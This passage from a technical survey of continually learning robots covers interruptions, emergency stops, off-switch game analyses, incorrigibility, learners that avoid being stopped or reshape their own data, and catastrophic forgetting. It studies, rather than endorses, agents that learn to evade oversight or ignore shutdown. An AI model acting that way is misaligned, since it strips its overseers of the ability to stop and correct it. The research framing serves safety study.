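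The nearest evidence that people do become less careful comes from Sagheb and colleagues' driving study, in which people yielded less as they got to know the robot car. This evidence is indirect because the participants were in a simulation and risked losing points, not being injured. Sagheb and colleagues also note that as self-driving cars spread, people expect to be able to follow them more closely, and they hold the cars more responsible for avoiding accidents. A robot that behaves well could therefore lead people to leave it a smaller safety margin.

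A robot can also have a good safety record because the people around it are cautious. Suppose a robot and a resident reach a doorway at the same time on 100 occasions, and the robot always goes first. If the resident steps back 98 times, there are two collisions. If she later steps back only 90 times in another 100 meetings, there are ten, although the robot's policy hasn't changed. By then the robot may have learned from its good record to go first in more places.

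Force has a similar problem. Treat a standing person as a rigid body. A horizontal push tips them over if it exceeds

m × g × x / h,

where m is their mass, g is gravity, x is the horizontal distance from their centre of mass to the edge of their feet, and h is the height of the push. For a 75-kilogram adult pushed at 1.2 metres with x at 12 centimetres, the limit is about 74 newtons. For a 15-kilogram child pushed at 0.8 metres with x at 8 centimetres, it is about 15. A robot that has learned to ease past adults with a 30-newton push would be using twice the force needed to tip the child over.

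These limits are rough because real people take a step to catch themselves. But an older person who weighs 75 kilograms may be slower to take that step and more likely to break a bone in a fall, and recognising children by their size would not protect this person.

Designers can avoid relying on people's caution by setting the robot's limits for the most vulnerable person who might come in and assuming that this person won't react. The robot can then learn to be more careful than the limits require, but never less. In a small kitchen, a robot that needs 1.85 metres of clearance would spend much of its time standing still. Slowing to 0.3 metres per second reduces the clearance to 0.68 metres, which is probably the better choice. The robot should also record how often people step back for it, so that its operators can see from a decline that the risk is growing before the first collision.

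## What interventions and emergency stops teach the robot

When stepping back isn't enough, people press a stop button, hold the arm or take over the controls. A robot with a fixed policy behaves the same way afterwards, but one that keeps learning has a recording of the interrupted attempt, which its software has to either delete or use as some kind of training data.

### Two routes through a house

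Suppose a delivery robot can go through the hallway or the dining room. People stop the robot on half of its hallway trips. A completed hallway trip is worth 10 and a stopped one earns 0. A dining room trip is worth 7, and nobody stops the robot there. Designers can discard the stopped trips, count them like any others, subtract a penalty for each stop (5 in this example), or have the robot imitate what the person did after taking over.

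| Treatment of stopped trips | Estimated value of the hallway | Route the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 10 | Hallway |
| Count as 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | Dining room |
| Penalise by 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 | Dining room |
| Imitate the correction | None | Depends on the correction |

Through imitation, the robot learns a movement to copy instead of a value. If people always steer it back towards the dining room, it learns to turn round halfway down the hallway, but it may still go into the hallway first.

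The right treatment depends on why people stopped the robot. Perhaps a toddler plays in the hallway, and every stop prevented a collision that the family would rate at −20. With nobody there to stop the robot, the hallway is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, and the robot should avoid it. A robot that discards the stopped trips values the hallway at 10 instead of −5, so it keeps driving at the toddler and relies on a person to stop it every time.

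But perhaps a technician was stopping the robot in the hallway to inspect its wheels. Those trips would otherwise have gone well, so a robot that switches to the dining room loses 3 per trip. It has also learned to avoid the place where people stop it, which nobody intended.

Discarding interrupted trips can bias the robot's estimates even when the stops have nothing to do with danger. If the technician stops the robot only when the hallway is crowded, the robot learns only from uncrowded trips and still values the hallway at 10. If half the trips are crowded and would have been worth 2, the hallway is worth only 6 on average.

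A second stop button, for stops that aren't the robot's fault, would help. Suppose that out of 100 trips, the robot completes 50, earning 10 for each, the technician stops 40 and a parent stops 10 to protect the toddler. If the robot ignores the technician's stops and loses 5 for each of the parent's, the hallway has a value of (500 − 50)/60, or 7.5, and the robot keeps using it. With a penalty of 20, the value is 5 and the robot avoids it, so somebody still has to decide how heavily to penalise a near-collision.

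### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies stops from which a robot should learn nothing. In its example, a robot earns 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors. An outdoor trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot has more reason to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

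The usual explanation of misbehaviour doesn't fit this case well. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers wrote the right reward for the task. Yet more data would only make the robot surer that going outside earns little reward, which by Amodei and colleagues' test suggests that the objective is wrong. The problem arises because the robot is learning what is best given the interruptions, while the designers want it to do what would be best without them.

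Roughly, Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, however often people have interrupted it, it comes to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, as if the robot had chosen to stop, and not as something the world did to it. Whether this is enough depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules adjust the value estimate Q(s, a) towards these targets:

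Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action),

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken).

Halfway down the hallway, the robot can carry on for a reward of 10 or halt for a reward of 0. People make it halt half the time. If we ignore discounting and exploration, Q-learning assigns this point a value of 10 because it uses the value of the best available action, even when people stop the robot from taking it. Sarsa averages the values of the actions that occurred and assigns 5. A Q-learning robot therefore keeps choosing the hallway, while a Sarsa robot switches to the dining room. Orseau and Armstrong fix this in Sarsa by replacing the forced action in its target with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

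How the software records a stop matters as much as the learning algorithm. If the log shows that the robot chose to carry on and the trip then ended with a reward of 0, Q-learning also averages the rewards of 10 and 0 and gets 5. An engineer could choose a safely interruptible algorithm and lose its benefit through one line of logging code.

The proof also has conditions that a home robot can't meet. It assumes a finite number of situations, each of which the robot can reach from every other, but a robot that breaks a glass can't return to the situation before it broke. The robot must also keep finding out what happens when it isn't interrupted, so the stop command has to fail sometimes. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the command fails with a probability of up to c/√n after n visits to a situation, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, that is one press in ten after 100 visits and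 one in a hundred after 10,000. A real emergency stop has to work every time, so the proof doesn't cover a situation in which people always use it. Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safe in this sense.

Safe interruptibility is the wrong goal when the toddler is in the hallway. A correct reward would subtract 20 for a collision, but if a parent always steps in, the robot never receives that penalty and has no reason to lower its estimate.

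### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, take the opposite approach and treat a stop as evidence about what people want. A robot is considering some action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The argument that it should let the person decide has four premises:

1. The robot's only goal is to maximise the person's utility, U.
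2. It is uncertain about U and thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for the person.
3. The person knows whether U is positive and allows the action only if it is.
4. Asking costs nothing, and switching off has a utility of 0.

Acting at once is then worth the average of U. If the robot asks first, the person blocks the action whenever U is negative, so those values count as 0 in the average. Asking therefore can't be worse than acting at once or switching off, which is worth 0.

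Suppose the robot wants to clear the dining table. It estimates a 90% chance that this would help, worth 45 on average, and a 10% chance that it would disturb a half-finished jigsaw, worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 5 = 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The robot gains 0.5 by leaving the decision to the resident.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) challenges the third premise with these numbers, using an example about booking a hotel. If the resident gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. People mishear, change their minds and press the wrong button more often than that. At an error rate of 2%, the robot would do better to clear the table even after a no, because the no is too likely to be a mistake.

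Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, giving the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to a toddler who is its only passenger. They show that a robot has less incentive to defer as it becomes more certain, which is a serious problem for a robot that keeps learning. If months of experience raise its confidence about the table from 90% to 99%, the highest human error rate at which it should still ask falls from 1.2% to about 0.1%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

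The robot may also be wrong about what U could be, which undermines the first two premises. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives a robot a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which makes it count a large loss as a large gain. In half of those cases it ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50, so the average loss across all cases is 2.5. The largest possible gain in this game is 2, so the game isn't worth playing whatever instructions the person gives. When Carey adds a hard-coded stop that the robot must obey, the average result rises to 0.9. The designers then have to get one small component right instead of the robot's whole model of human values. But Carey finds that a faulty robot with such a stop can still have an incentive to avoid situations where people could use the stop.

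The third premise also requires the person to know enough to judge the action. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new system. All four combinations are equally likely:

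| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best joint plan therefore has the assistant act without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Knowledge is split in the same way when a robot arm senses a pan slipping and the cook sees a child behind the arm, although the two could often solve the problem by sharing what they know.

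The fourth premise fails whenever answering takes effort, and a resident who has to approve every cup will soon stop reading the questions. The game also ends after one decision, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves repeated interaction, which is normal for a household robot, to future work. The basic idea that a robot should read a stop as information about what people want still seems right for the toddler in the hallway, but it would mislead the robot about the technician, who doesn't object to the route.

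### Robots that learn from takeovers

Designers of learning robots in laboratories turn each stop into a penalty for the robot to avoid or a movement for it to copy. These robots don't usually reason about anyone's utility.

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) did the first of these with a wheeled robot on pavements. A person followed the robot with a remote control and switched off its autonomy (a *disengagement*) when it hit something or drove into a street or driveway. Over six hours and 17.4 kilometres this happened 1,926 times, or about once every 9 metres. A network learned to predict which steering commands would lead to a disengagement, and the robot then chose commands with a low predicted risk.

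On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for a policy that imitated the same recordings and 2 metres for an earlier reinforcement learning method. The imitation policy's training data left out the most informative moments, those within 2 metres of a disengagement. The methods also differ in other ways, but a gap this large is good evidence that stops are worth learning from.

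After further training on 1.3 kilometres of another pavement, the average distance between disengagements there rose from 101 to 218 metres, as disengagements fell from about 13 to 6. The test used the same stretch that supplied the extra data, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the robot would do in new places.

Kahn and colleagues' robot learned to avoid being stopped. Its designers wanted this, because the person stopped it only for collisions, streets and driveways. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) states openly that this approach requires people to be more likely to step in when the robot is doing badly. Its method gives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, with no separate reward for the task.

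One method lowers the robot's reward when a person intervenes, instead of training the robot to imitate the correction, because people often correct robots badly. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a crash, a car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, while a car that loses reward for the intervention can learn to slow down earlier. In simulated control tasks, this method did two to three times as well on average as the best methods that imitate corrections, and its advantage grew as the corrections got worse. But the robot gets the highest possible reward, 0, for both a perfect delivery and a dangerous one that nobody noticed.

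Other systems learn from the corrections themselves. In Sirius, described by Wan and colleagues, an operator takes over a working robot arm at difficult moments. Training then weights each recorded intervention by how reliable the robot had been in that situation. HIL-SERL stores the corrections with demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, and uses them all for reinforcement learning. According to the survey, it reaches near-perfect success on precise tasks within a few hours.

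Deng and colleagues got weaker results from HIL-SERL when they used it as the baseline for UniIntervene, their system for rescuing a stalled robot. They ran 20 test attempts at each of five tasks, including inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

| Training method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating 20 demonstrations per task | 54% | – |
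| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The seven-point gain in success over HIL-SERL alone could be due to chance, since each method had only 100 attempts. The reduction in human control is more convincing because it appeared in all five tasks. On the towel task, for instance, human control fell from 49.8% to 24.1% of steps.

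Controlling the robot is only part of the human effort, though. Deng and colleagues still rely on people for rare or unsafe failures, so somebody also has to watch the other 85% of the steps. In some systems, including the reset systems described earlier, the robot asks for help instead. Sirius-Fleet, which predicts failures across a group of robots, relaxes its threshold for asking as the policies improve, so the number of requests falls partly because the robots are better and partly because the threshold has changed.

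### When the operator gets tired

Kahn and colleagues call constant monitoring tedious and costly. Stops, like praise, depend on the person as well as the robot, and a tired person will miss some of the robot's mistakes. If a company measures progress by the number of stops, it can't tell whether a drop means that the robot has improved or that the operator is tired.

In the earlier example of the hallway with the toddler, a log of 80 deliveries and 20 stops could come from a tired operator or from a safer robot. If 50 of every 100 trips become dangerous, an alert operator stops all 50. A tired one stops only 20, and the other 30 end in a delivery and a near miss that the reward doesn't count. If the robot has learned to slow down near the toddler, so that only 20 trips become dangerous, an alert operator stops all 20.

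The learner can't distinguish them either. If the operator stops a share p of the trips and each stop costs 5, the robot values the hallway at

10 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 10 − 15p.

With half the trips stopped, the hallway is worth 2.5, and the robot uses the dining room. When p falls below 0.2, the hallway is worth more than 7, so a robot that still tries it occasionally will go back to using it. By missing stops, the tired operator has then retrained the robot to take the dangerous route. Under Luo, Dong and colleagues' reward, the near-collisions the operator missed would even earn the maximum score.

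A robot that keeps learning may carry what it learns from a tired operator into the next shift, or pass it to a whole fleet, whereas the danger with a robot that doesn't learn lasts only while the operator is tired.

Engineers can check for this by having a second person review recordings of trips that nobody stopped. In a random sample of 50, the reviewer should find about 19 near misses if the operator is tired and none if the robot has improved. Engineers could also stage a few harmless mistakes, see how many the operator catches, and leave the staged trips out of the training data. Either check takes some of the human effort that fewer stops were supposed to save.

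### What Berkeley planned to test

In 2017, Levine and Dragan planned to test whether robots learn to evade oversight. People would repeatedly interfere with a physical robot as it learned from a fixed reward, either by stopping it or by guiding it through the task properly. The researchers wanted to know how long any evasion would take to develop, how people could recognise it, and whether it would work on different people. They also planned to watch how newcomers tried to correct a robot with words, gestures or their hands, and to use what they saw to design better controls.

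Of the physical experiments described here, Kahn and colleagues' experiment with a pavement robot comes closest to such a test. The robot learned to avoid being stopped, but it did so by driving better. Neither that experiment nor Deng and colleagues' showed a robot preventing people from stopping it while it continued to behave badly. Neither was designed to look for this, so the results don't rule it out.

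To test whether a robot learns to avoid being stopped, researchers would need stops that don't indicate danger. They could let the robot learn two safe routes, one worth 10 and one worth 7, and then stop it on the better route whenever a coin lands heads. If it switches to the other route, it has learned to avoid the stops themselves. The route example predicts that any learner that counts a stopped trip as an ordinary failure will switch, even if it has no concept of oversight.

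## How a robot's own experience can make it worse

A robot can learn bad habits even when nobody interrupts it, because its own actions determine much of the data it learns from. An update that improves one skill can also damage another that the robot has not used for weeks.

### Practising what already works

The grasping robot in Levine and Dragan's proposal came to prefer rubber erasers because it had found a way to grasp them early on. Levine and Dragan give no figures, but early success probably raised the robot's estimate of its chances with erasers, so it picked them more often, collected more data about them and got better at grasping them. Its estimates for other objects would have stayed low because it hardly ever tried them.

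Suppose a bin holds ten kinds of object. In 95% of its grasps, the robot chooses the kind with the highest estimated success rate, and in the other 5% it picks a kind at random. It succeeds with 90% of erasers and 25% of everything else, but 100 practice grasps with any other kind would raise its success rate with that kind to 95%. Each of the other kinds gets only 0.5% of the grasps, so that much practice takes 20,000 grasps. Until then, the robot's logged success rate is about 87%. If people asked for all ten kinds equally often, the rate would be about 32%.

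This robot would prefer the other objects if it had perfect knowledge, so its objective is sound by Amodei and colleagues' test. But if erasers were the easiest objects to grasp, a reward for any successful grasp would always favour them, and designers who wanted an empty bin would have written the wrong reward. An engineer can find out whether the data or the reward is at fault by choosing the robot's objects for a while. If the robot stops preferring erasers after practising with the others, the data caused the preference. Assigning objects at random is also the simplest remedy, although a company with orders to pack may not want the extra failures.

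*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes that a learner causes in its own input data. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a good collision warning changes its own data by preventing crashes. Krueger and colleagues worry about learners that improve their scores by causing a shift nobody wanted. Nothing suggests that the eraser robot gained from its narrow data, but a fleet could create such a gain by accident.

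In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both if it ignores the effect on later rounds. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first one vary less in the next round, and so easier to predict. Ordinary training didn't exploit this, because each update is based only on the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners could then start to use their predictions to make the next round easier, although the measure of error was the same.

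A fleet operator does something similar when they try several versions of a policy in different homes for a month and keep the best one. In the earlier hallway example, a version that happens to teach the resident to move her chairs will be faster by the end of the month, so the operator will copy it to every home, even if no single attempt rewards the teaching.

To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the learners among environments, so that none stays long enough to benefit from a change it made. This worked in their small tests but not in a simulated news recommender, and they didn't try it on robots. In homes, rotation would also stop a robot from adapting to the people it lives with, which is much of the reason for letting it learn there.

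### How new training overwrites an old skill

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of an earlier skill caused by training on new data. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many skills. Suppose a tiny network sets a robot's gripping force from two inputs, each either 0 or 1:

force = w₁ × (is it a drinking vessel?) + w₂ × (is it thin glass?)

After training, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is −6, so the robot holds a mug with 10 newtons and a wine glass with 4. The family then buys heavier mugs, which need 14 newtons, and uses only those for a month. Training raises w₁ to 14 but does not change w₂, because the thin-glass input is 0 in every new example. When the robot next picks up a wine glass, it squeezes with 8 newtons, twice as hard as it should.

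The month's data was correct, the reward may have been perfect, and the robot's success rate even went up. Someone would have had to test the robot with a wine glass after the update to detect the damage.

### A hazard that appears once in 10,000 attempts

Safety behaviour is especially easy to lose if the robot rarely needs it. Suppose a child's hand appears in the robot's path once in 10,000 attempts, and the robot trains on its latest 2,000 attempts. The probability that this memory contains no example is

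0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

Sixteen robots that make 960 attempts a day between them fill a memory of 2,000 attempts in about two days. The hand appears only about once every ten days, or once in roughly 10,000 attempts, so the memory usually contains no example of it. Even a memory of 10,000 attempts would contain no example 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one, the memory would have to hold about 30,000.

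A robot that learns to avoid a danger can also lose its record of that danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) points out that a learner that stays away from disasters fills its memory with safe attempts. Once the last disaster has dropped out of memory, nothing in the training data discourages the learner from returning to the danger.

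Lipton and colleagues used a toy game to show that a learner can get worse with more training. The player scores more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. A standard learner quickly learned where to stop, but after more training it went back to walking uphill every time and fell. They compare the game to a robot barber that gets better feedback the closer it shaves.

Their remedy is a second network that estimates F, the probability of a disaster within a set number of steps. It trains on a separate memory of the moments before past disasters, which the system never deletes. Half of its training examples come from this memory, however rare disasters have become. The main learner's target is then

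target = reward + best estimated value at the next state − λ × F(next state),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the hill game, every learner with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs. Simply replaying past disasters more often in the ordinary memory did not help. The warning also has to come early enough. In a pole-balancing task, some learners warned only five moves before a fall kept failing, because by then it was too late to recover.

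Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. If it spends at most a share ε of its time there, the average reward drops by at most λ × ε. But the robot barber in their own example would spend all day a few millimetres from cutting someone, and many household robots will work within reach of people. The danger memory also needs examples, and those involving a child's hand would have to come from staged scenes.

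*Trial without Error* (2017) reports a similar problem in the video game Pong. An overseer blocked catastrophic moves, but the trained agent still attempted one about once every 100 games. The researchers attribute these repeated attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. The rate fell only when they switched off learning, which isn't an option for a robot that is supposed to keep learning.

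### Do large pretrained models forget less?

The learners in those games were small networks trained from scratch. Some results from 2026 suggest that vision-language-action models, which start with extensive general training, are much harder to damage.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested two such models on sequences of ten simulated tasks, which they learned by imitating demonstrations. The researchers mixed stored examples from earlier tasks into the training, a method called *replay*. With 20% of the old data stored, one pretrained model lost an average of 2.7 percentage points on earlier tasks, and the other gained 1.6. Three smaller networks lost 13 to 25 points. With only 2% stored, the pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points and the smaller networks lost 40 to 50.

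Without replay, though, the pretrained models lost 56 to 76 points. One of them later recovered its lost skills with 6% to 11% of the original training, so it had kept part of the knowledge. If a robot forgets how to fold towels, somebody can notice the failure and retrain it. But if it has forgotten to avoid people's hands, it could injure someone before anybody notices that it needs retraining.

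Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, got rid of forgetting without replay. Their simulated robots learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, and lost at most 1 percentage point on earlier tasks across three sets of tasks. The recipe has three parts: a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning from the robot's current attempts, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

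W = W₀ + BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W₀.

Forgetting increased when Hu and colleagues changed any one part of this method. It rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points when they trained on demonstrations instead of using reinforcement learning, and to 40.9 when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. A small network lost 11.4 points and ended with an average success rate of only 13%. Hu and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning changes how often the robot takes actions it already uses, so the policy moves gradually. Imitation can force the robot towards movements it would never have made, which disturbs more of what it knew.

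This is encouraging, but fleets such as Wang and colleagues' also train on demonstrations, corrections and older recordings, which Hu and colleagues' method does not use. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning won't strengthen a reaction to a hazard that never comes up during practice.

Results on physical arms look much worse when the model doesn't replay data from earlier tasks. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a pretrained model five one-armed tasks in sequence, then did the same with five two-armed tasks. Separate copies, each trained on a single task, averaged 86.9 out of 100 on the one-armed tasks. The model trained in sequence without replay ended at 31.4 and scored zero on hanging a cup on a rack. With replay, it averaged 97.2.

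| Training | Robots | Points lost on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without replay | Simulated | 56 to 76 |
| Imitation with replay of a fifth of the data | Simulated | −1.6 to 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA, no replay | Simulated | −2.4 to 1.0 |
| Imitation without replay | Physical arms | 69 to 81 |
| Imitation with replay | Physical arms | −1.9 to −1.5 |

A negative number means that performance on earlier tasks improved. The rows are only roughly comparable because Zhu and colleagues gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, while the others counted only successes.

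Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests underestimate forgetting because the tasks resemble one another, the models may have seen them in pretraining, and some tests scale the robot's movements using statistics from tasks it has not reached yet. These criticisms are fair, but the imitation results from simulated and physical tests mostly agree. In both, pretrained models forgot heavily without replay and hardly at all with it. The main exception is Hu and colleagues' recipe, which they tried only in simulation.

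Replay can work with very little data. Zhu and colleagues found that a memory with one demonstration of each earlier task cut the loss in performance on those tasks from 81 points to about 9. How often the learner trains on the memory matters more than how much it holds. When one training batch in twenty came from memory, the loss was 21 points. At one in five, performance on earlier tasks improved slightly, and at one in two the model had trouble learning anything new.

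The best replay setting also depends on which tasks come next. When one-armed and two-armed tasks alternated, replaying old data in one batch out of five was no longer enough, because training on one-armed tasks taught the other arm to stay still. Zhu and colleagues had to replay it more often and favour the two-armed tasks. The operator of a home robot wouldn't know in advance which tasks were coming.

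All of these tests measured performance on whole tasks, each with many demonstrations. Suppose only one of 500 demonstrations shows the arm stopping for a hand. If the robot keeps 20 of the 500 at random, as Zhu and colleagues' robot did by the fifth task, it has a 4% chance of keeping that one. The robot could lose its only example of stopping for a hand and still get a nearly perfect retention score.

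A robot can also lose general knowledge. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Actions as Language* that teaching a vision-language model to move a robot often weakens the reasoning and understanding it started with. The robot might then still do every task it has practised but become worse at understanding an unfamiliar warning. The paper's method describes movements in ordinary language, which makes the new data more like the data the model was first trained on, so small LoRA updates are enough to teach the movements.

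### Keeping to a safety limit while tasks change

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a learner can keep to a safety limit as its tasks change. In one test, a simulated arm learned to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer, then repeated all three. A coffee mug stood in the way, and the safety cost at each moment was the mug's tilt in degrees.

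Some of the learners used *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the table, forgetting is the drop in success when a task returned, divided by the arm's original gain from learning it.

| Learner | Tasks completed | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89% | 0.44 | 112,000 |
| With a limit on expected cost | 85% | 0.56 | 69,000 |
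| With EWC | 88% | 0.37 | 130,000 |
| With EWC and a penalty for tilting the mug | 14% | 0.07 | 25,000 |

The last learner scores best on forgetting and cost, but it completed only 14% of its tasks. An arm that completes few tasks has little to forget and rarely hits a mug. Cost also varied so much between runs that it is uncertain how the other learners rank on it.

The same combination, EWC with a penalty, did better on a simulated running robot that had to stay below a fixed speed while repeatedly losing and regaining a leg. Compared with the standard learner, it forgot less (0.18 against 0.24) and had a 95% lower safety cost, but it earned about a fifth less reward. The combination may therefore be enough when a safety rule is simple and never changes.

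Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) alone did not make the robots safe, as *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) had also reported. EWC preserves whatever the robot learned to do before, including unsafe behavior. Coursey and colleagues tried giving less protection to weights learned from unsafe moments, but the robots remained about as unsafe as without this change. Their tests also assume that the robot knows when its task has changed, but a robot working in a kitchen would not be told.

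### Replay, frozen skills and separate modules

Replay, one of the main remedies, keeps a few old wine-glass examples in the gripping network's training data along with the heavy mugs. Training can then fit both kinds of example by setting w₁ to 14 and w₂ to −10, which gives a grip force of 14 newtons for the mugs and 4 for the glass.

EWC instead adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

total loss = new error + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²,

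where Fᵢ measures how much the old behaviour depended on weight i. If the penalty counts as much as the new error, w₁ stops halfway, at 12. The robot then holds the heavy mugs too loosely and still squeezes the wine glass with 6 newtons instead of 4. Freezing the old weights completely protects the glass, but the robot never learns to hold the mugs.

A separate module leaves the old weights unchanged and adds a new one for heavy mugs. The robot can then grip both heavy mugs and wine glasses correctly, as long as it always selects the right module. If it uses the heavy-mug module for a wine glass, it breaks the glass even though it hasn't forgotten how to grip one.

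Most of the evidence favours replay for ordinary skills. *Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2020) shows that methods which only protect weights can't teach a network to distinguish things it learned at different times, because it never trains on them together. In the simulated imitation tests, EWC hardly reduced forgetting, while replay nearly eliminated it.

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the remedies for forgetting lowered success when there was almost no forgetting to prevent. On one set of tasks, success averaged 81.2% with no remedy, 80.2% with replay, 79.6% with separate modules and 66.1% with EWC. Separate modules prevented all forgetting, but practice on one task didn't help with any other.

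Replay probably has bigger drawbacks than the storage it needs. Zhu and colleagues' 4,000 demonstrations take up 35 gigabytes, or about 9 megabytes each. At that size, a robot that records 60 attempts a day would produce about 190 gigabytes a year, which a company can easily store. But the recordings show people's kitchens, and residents may not want a company to keep the footage for years. If a resident asks the company to delete it, the robot may lose the examples that keep it from forgetting an old skill. Replay also lengthened Zhu and colleagues' training by a quarter for each new task.

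*Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines all three remedies. Separate teacher policies learn new skills by reinforcement learning, and a single student policy learns to imitate them. The student keeps less than 10% of the old demonstrations, adds modules when its existing ones are all in heavy use, and freezes parts of the network during training. In simulated tasks, it forgot almost nothing. However, the method requires training all the teachers and providing a reference recording to identify each task.

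He et al. warn that a limited memory may leave out rare but important behaviour. Their student's memory favours demonstrations that differ from one another, which should help it keep unusual events. But it compares averages over stretches of each recording, so a hand visible for half a second might barely change the average.

If a robot needs a reaction only once in 10,000 attempts, it is probably safest to keep that reaction outside the learning network, in a fallback controller that does not learn, like the one in CogRun. Later learning cannot overwrite the reaction there. The controller can still go out of date as the robot's body wears, so engineers would have to test it from time to time.

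### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called *loss of plasticity*. One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If training pushes the unit's input below zero in every situation, the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to its weights then don't affect its output, so training has no information about how to adjust them, and the unit keeps outputting 0.

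Dohare and colleagues did much of the early work on this problem. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), networks that had to follow a slowly changing pattern did well at first, then made larger and larger errors, at every learning speed and with every type of unit the researchers tried. They also built Slippery Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose floor friction changes every 10 million steps. The usual friction is 1.5, and each new value comes from a range between 0.0001 and 10,000.

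In the version Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, a standard learner walked worse and worse as the changes continued. Regularly resetting a few little-used units to random weights, together with a mild penalty on large weights, largely prevented the decline.

The changes in Slippery Ant are far more extreme than those in a home. Real friction values run from about 0.05 for ice to about 1 for dry rubber, and only about one in six of the values drawn in Slippery Ant falls in that range. The time scale is also very long. The Open Ant, the small walking robot described earlier, takes a step every 0.12 seconds, so 10 million steps would take it two weeks without a break. Its 80-minute trials had 40,000 steps each, far too few to show whether the same thing would happen to a physical robot.

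Later work has found the problem in many other learners. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that two standard methods can almost stop updating their networks when their tasks keep changing. Units that respond to both positive and negative inputs helped, but the learners still forgot earlier tasks. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found the problem throughout its grid worlds and video games. Several published remedies failed there, and some were worse than doing nothing, but a group of "regenerative" methods worked consistently.

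*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes a method of this kind, which keeps pulling the weights back towards their initial values. This is almost the opposite of EWC, which holds them near the values that worked for earlier tasks. A robot that needs both to remember and to keep learning has to balance the two, and He and colleagues also warn that protecting old weights too strictly makes a network less able to learn.

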